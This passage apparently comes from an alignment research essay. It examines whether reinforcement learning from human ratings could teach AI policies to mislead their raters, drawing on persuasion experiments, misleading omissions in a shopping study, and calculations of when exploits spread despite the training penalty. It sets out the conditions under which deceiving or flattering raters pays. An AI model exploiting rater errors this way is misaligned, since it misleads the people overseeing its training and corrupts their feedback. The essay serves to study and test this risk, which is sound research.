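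The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims a partner made had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

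In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and conversations with an AI by 21 pence.

These effects are large, but the researchers instructed the models to persuade and told them which strategy to use. No model learned from these participants' reactions, so the experiments don't show whether training on ratings makes a model try to mislead its raters. The policy positions also had no correct answer, and nobody had asked the participants to check anything, whereas a paid rater knows that the text comes from an AI and has instructions to look for mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned system could persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

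The results do reduce how much a policy would have to learn in training. A policy that can already produce dozens of plausible claims in a few minutes does not need to learn persuasion from raters' mistakes. If raters approve of claim-heavy answers, training only has to make such answers more common.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is partly reassuring about elections but less so about training, because a rater usually gives a verdict within minutes, and the reward model learns from it whether or not the rater would still agree the next day.

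The claim counts are also a reason to test a scripted annotator that favours answers with more checkable claims, whether true or false. This bias would have more support from human data than most scripted ones. However, the evidence comes from group averages and from opinions, and raters may judge a doubtful claim more harshly than someone chatting about public policy would.

### From present evidence to superhuman policies

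Concluding from these findings that a superhuman policy would exploit its human raters requires several further assumptions. The first is that raters' errors remain learnable. Errors that most people share, such as accepting a confident answer they can't check, should be easier to predict as models learn more about people. But raters can change, developers can replace them or give them better tools, and the policy's answers will change too. A weakness that raters showed on five-paragraph answers may not predict how they judge a large software project. The reward model also has to learn the error from a limited number of comparisons. An error that affects one pair in a thousand appears only about ten times in a set of 10,000 comparisons.

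Another assumption is that raters can't check the outcome later. Suppose a misleading answer scores one point higher than an honest one if nobody finds out, and four points lower if somebody does. It scores higher on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, hindsight removed much of the incentive for false claims, but not the incentive to hide a cheaper product. A more capable policy might find more omissions of this kind. Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful, such as a flaw in a bridge design that appears after thirty years, and others have too many causes to be traced to the advice.

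To learn an exploit, a model must also produce it during training. Eshuijs and colleagues' safety-trained models seldom produced the harmful advice that would have earned a reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how common an exploit can become. If an exploit earns 0.5 more reward and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, ideal training multiplies its odds by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. That would raise an exploit found in one in a million of the starting model's answers to only about one in 7,000, but it would raise one found in one in a hundred to 60%.

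Greater capability could move an exploit from the first group to the second. A model that understands people well may write a convincing but misleading argument on its first attempt, while a weaker model would need thousands. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment probably started with a similar advantage, because chatbots can already refuse a request and cite a policy. The penalty only holds back behaviour that was rare to begin with, whether that behaviour is harmful or useful.

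Even if all of this holds, a capable policy may get more approval by being right. The adviser in the COVID-19 experiment persuaded people more often when its position was correct, so a policy that could find the truth would gain approval by telling it. As policies become more capable, they should have to bluff on fewer questions.

The incentive reverses where raters prefer the wrong answer. Suppose raters hold correct beliefs about 90 questions and share a misconception about another 10. Rewarding agreement with them doesn't reduce the accuracy of a policy that already makes the same ten errors, but it rewards a policy that can answer all 100 questions correctly for getting ten wrong. The same rater errors therefore do more damage to the more capable policy. An experimenter could reproduce this by giving a scripted annotator false beliefs about questions the policy can answer correctly, then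 measuring how many of its correct answers the policy abandons.
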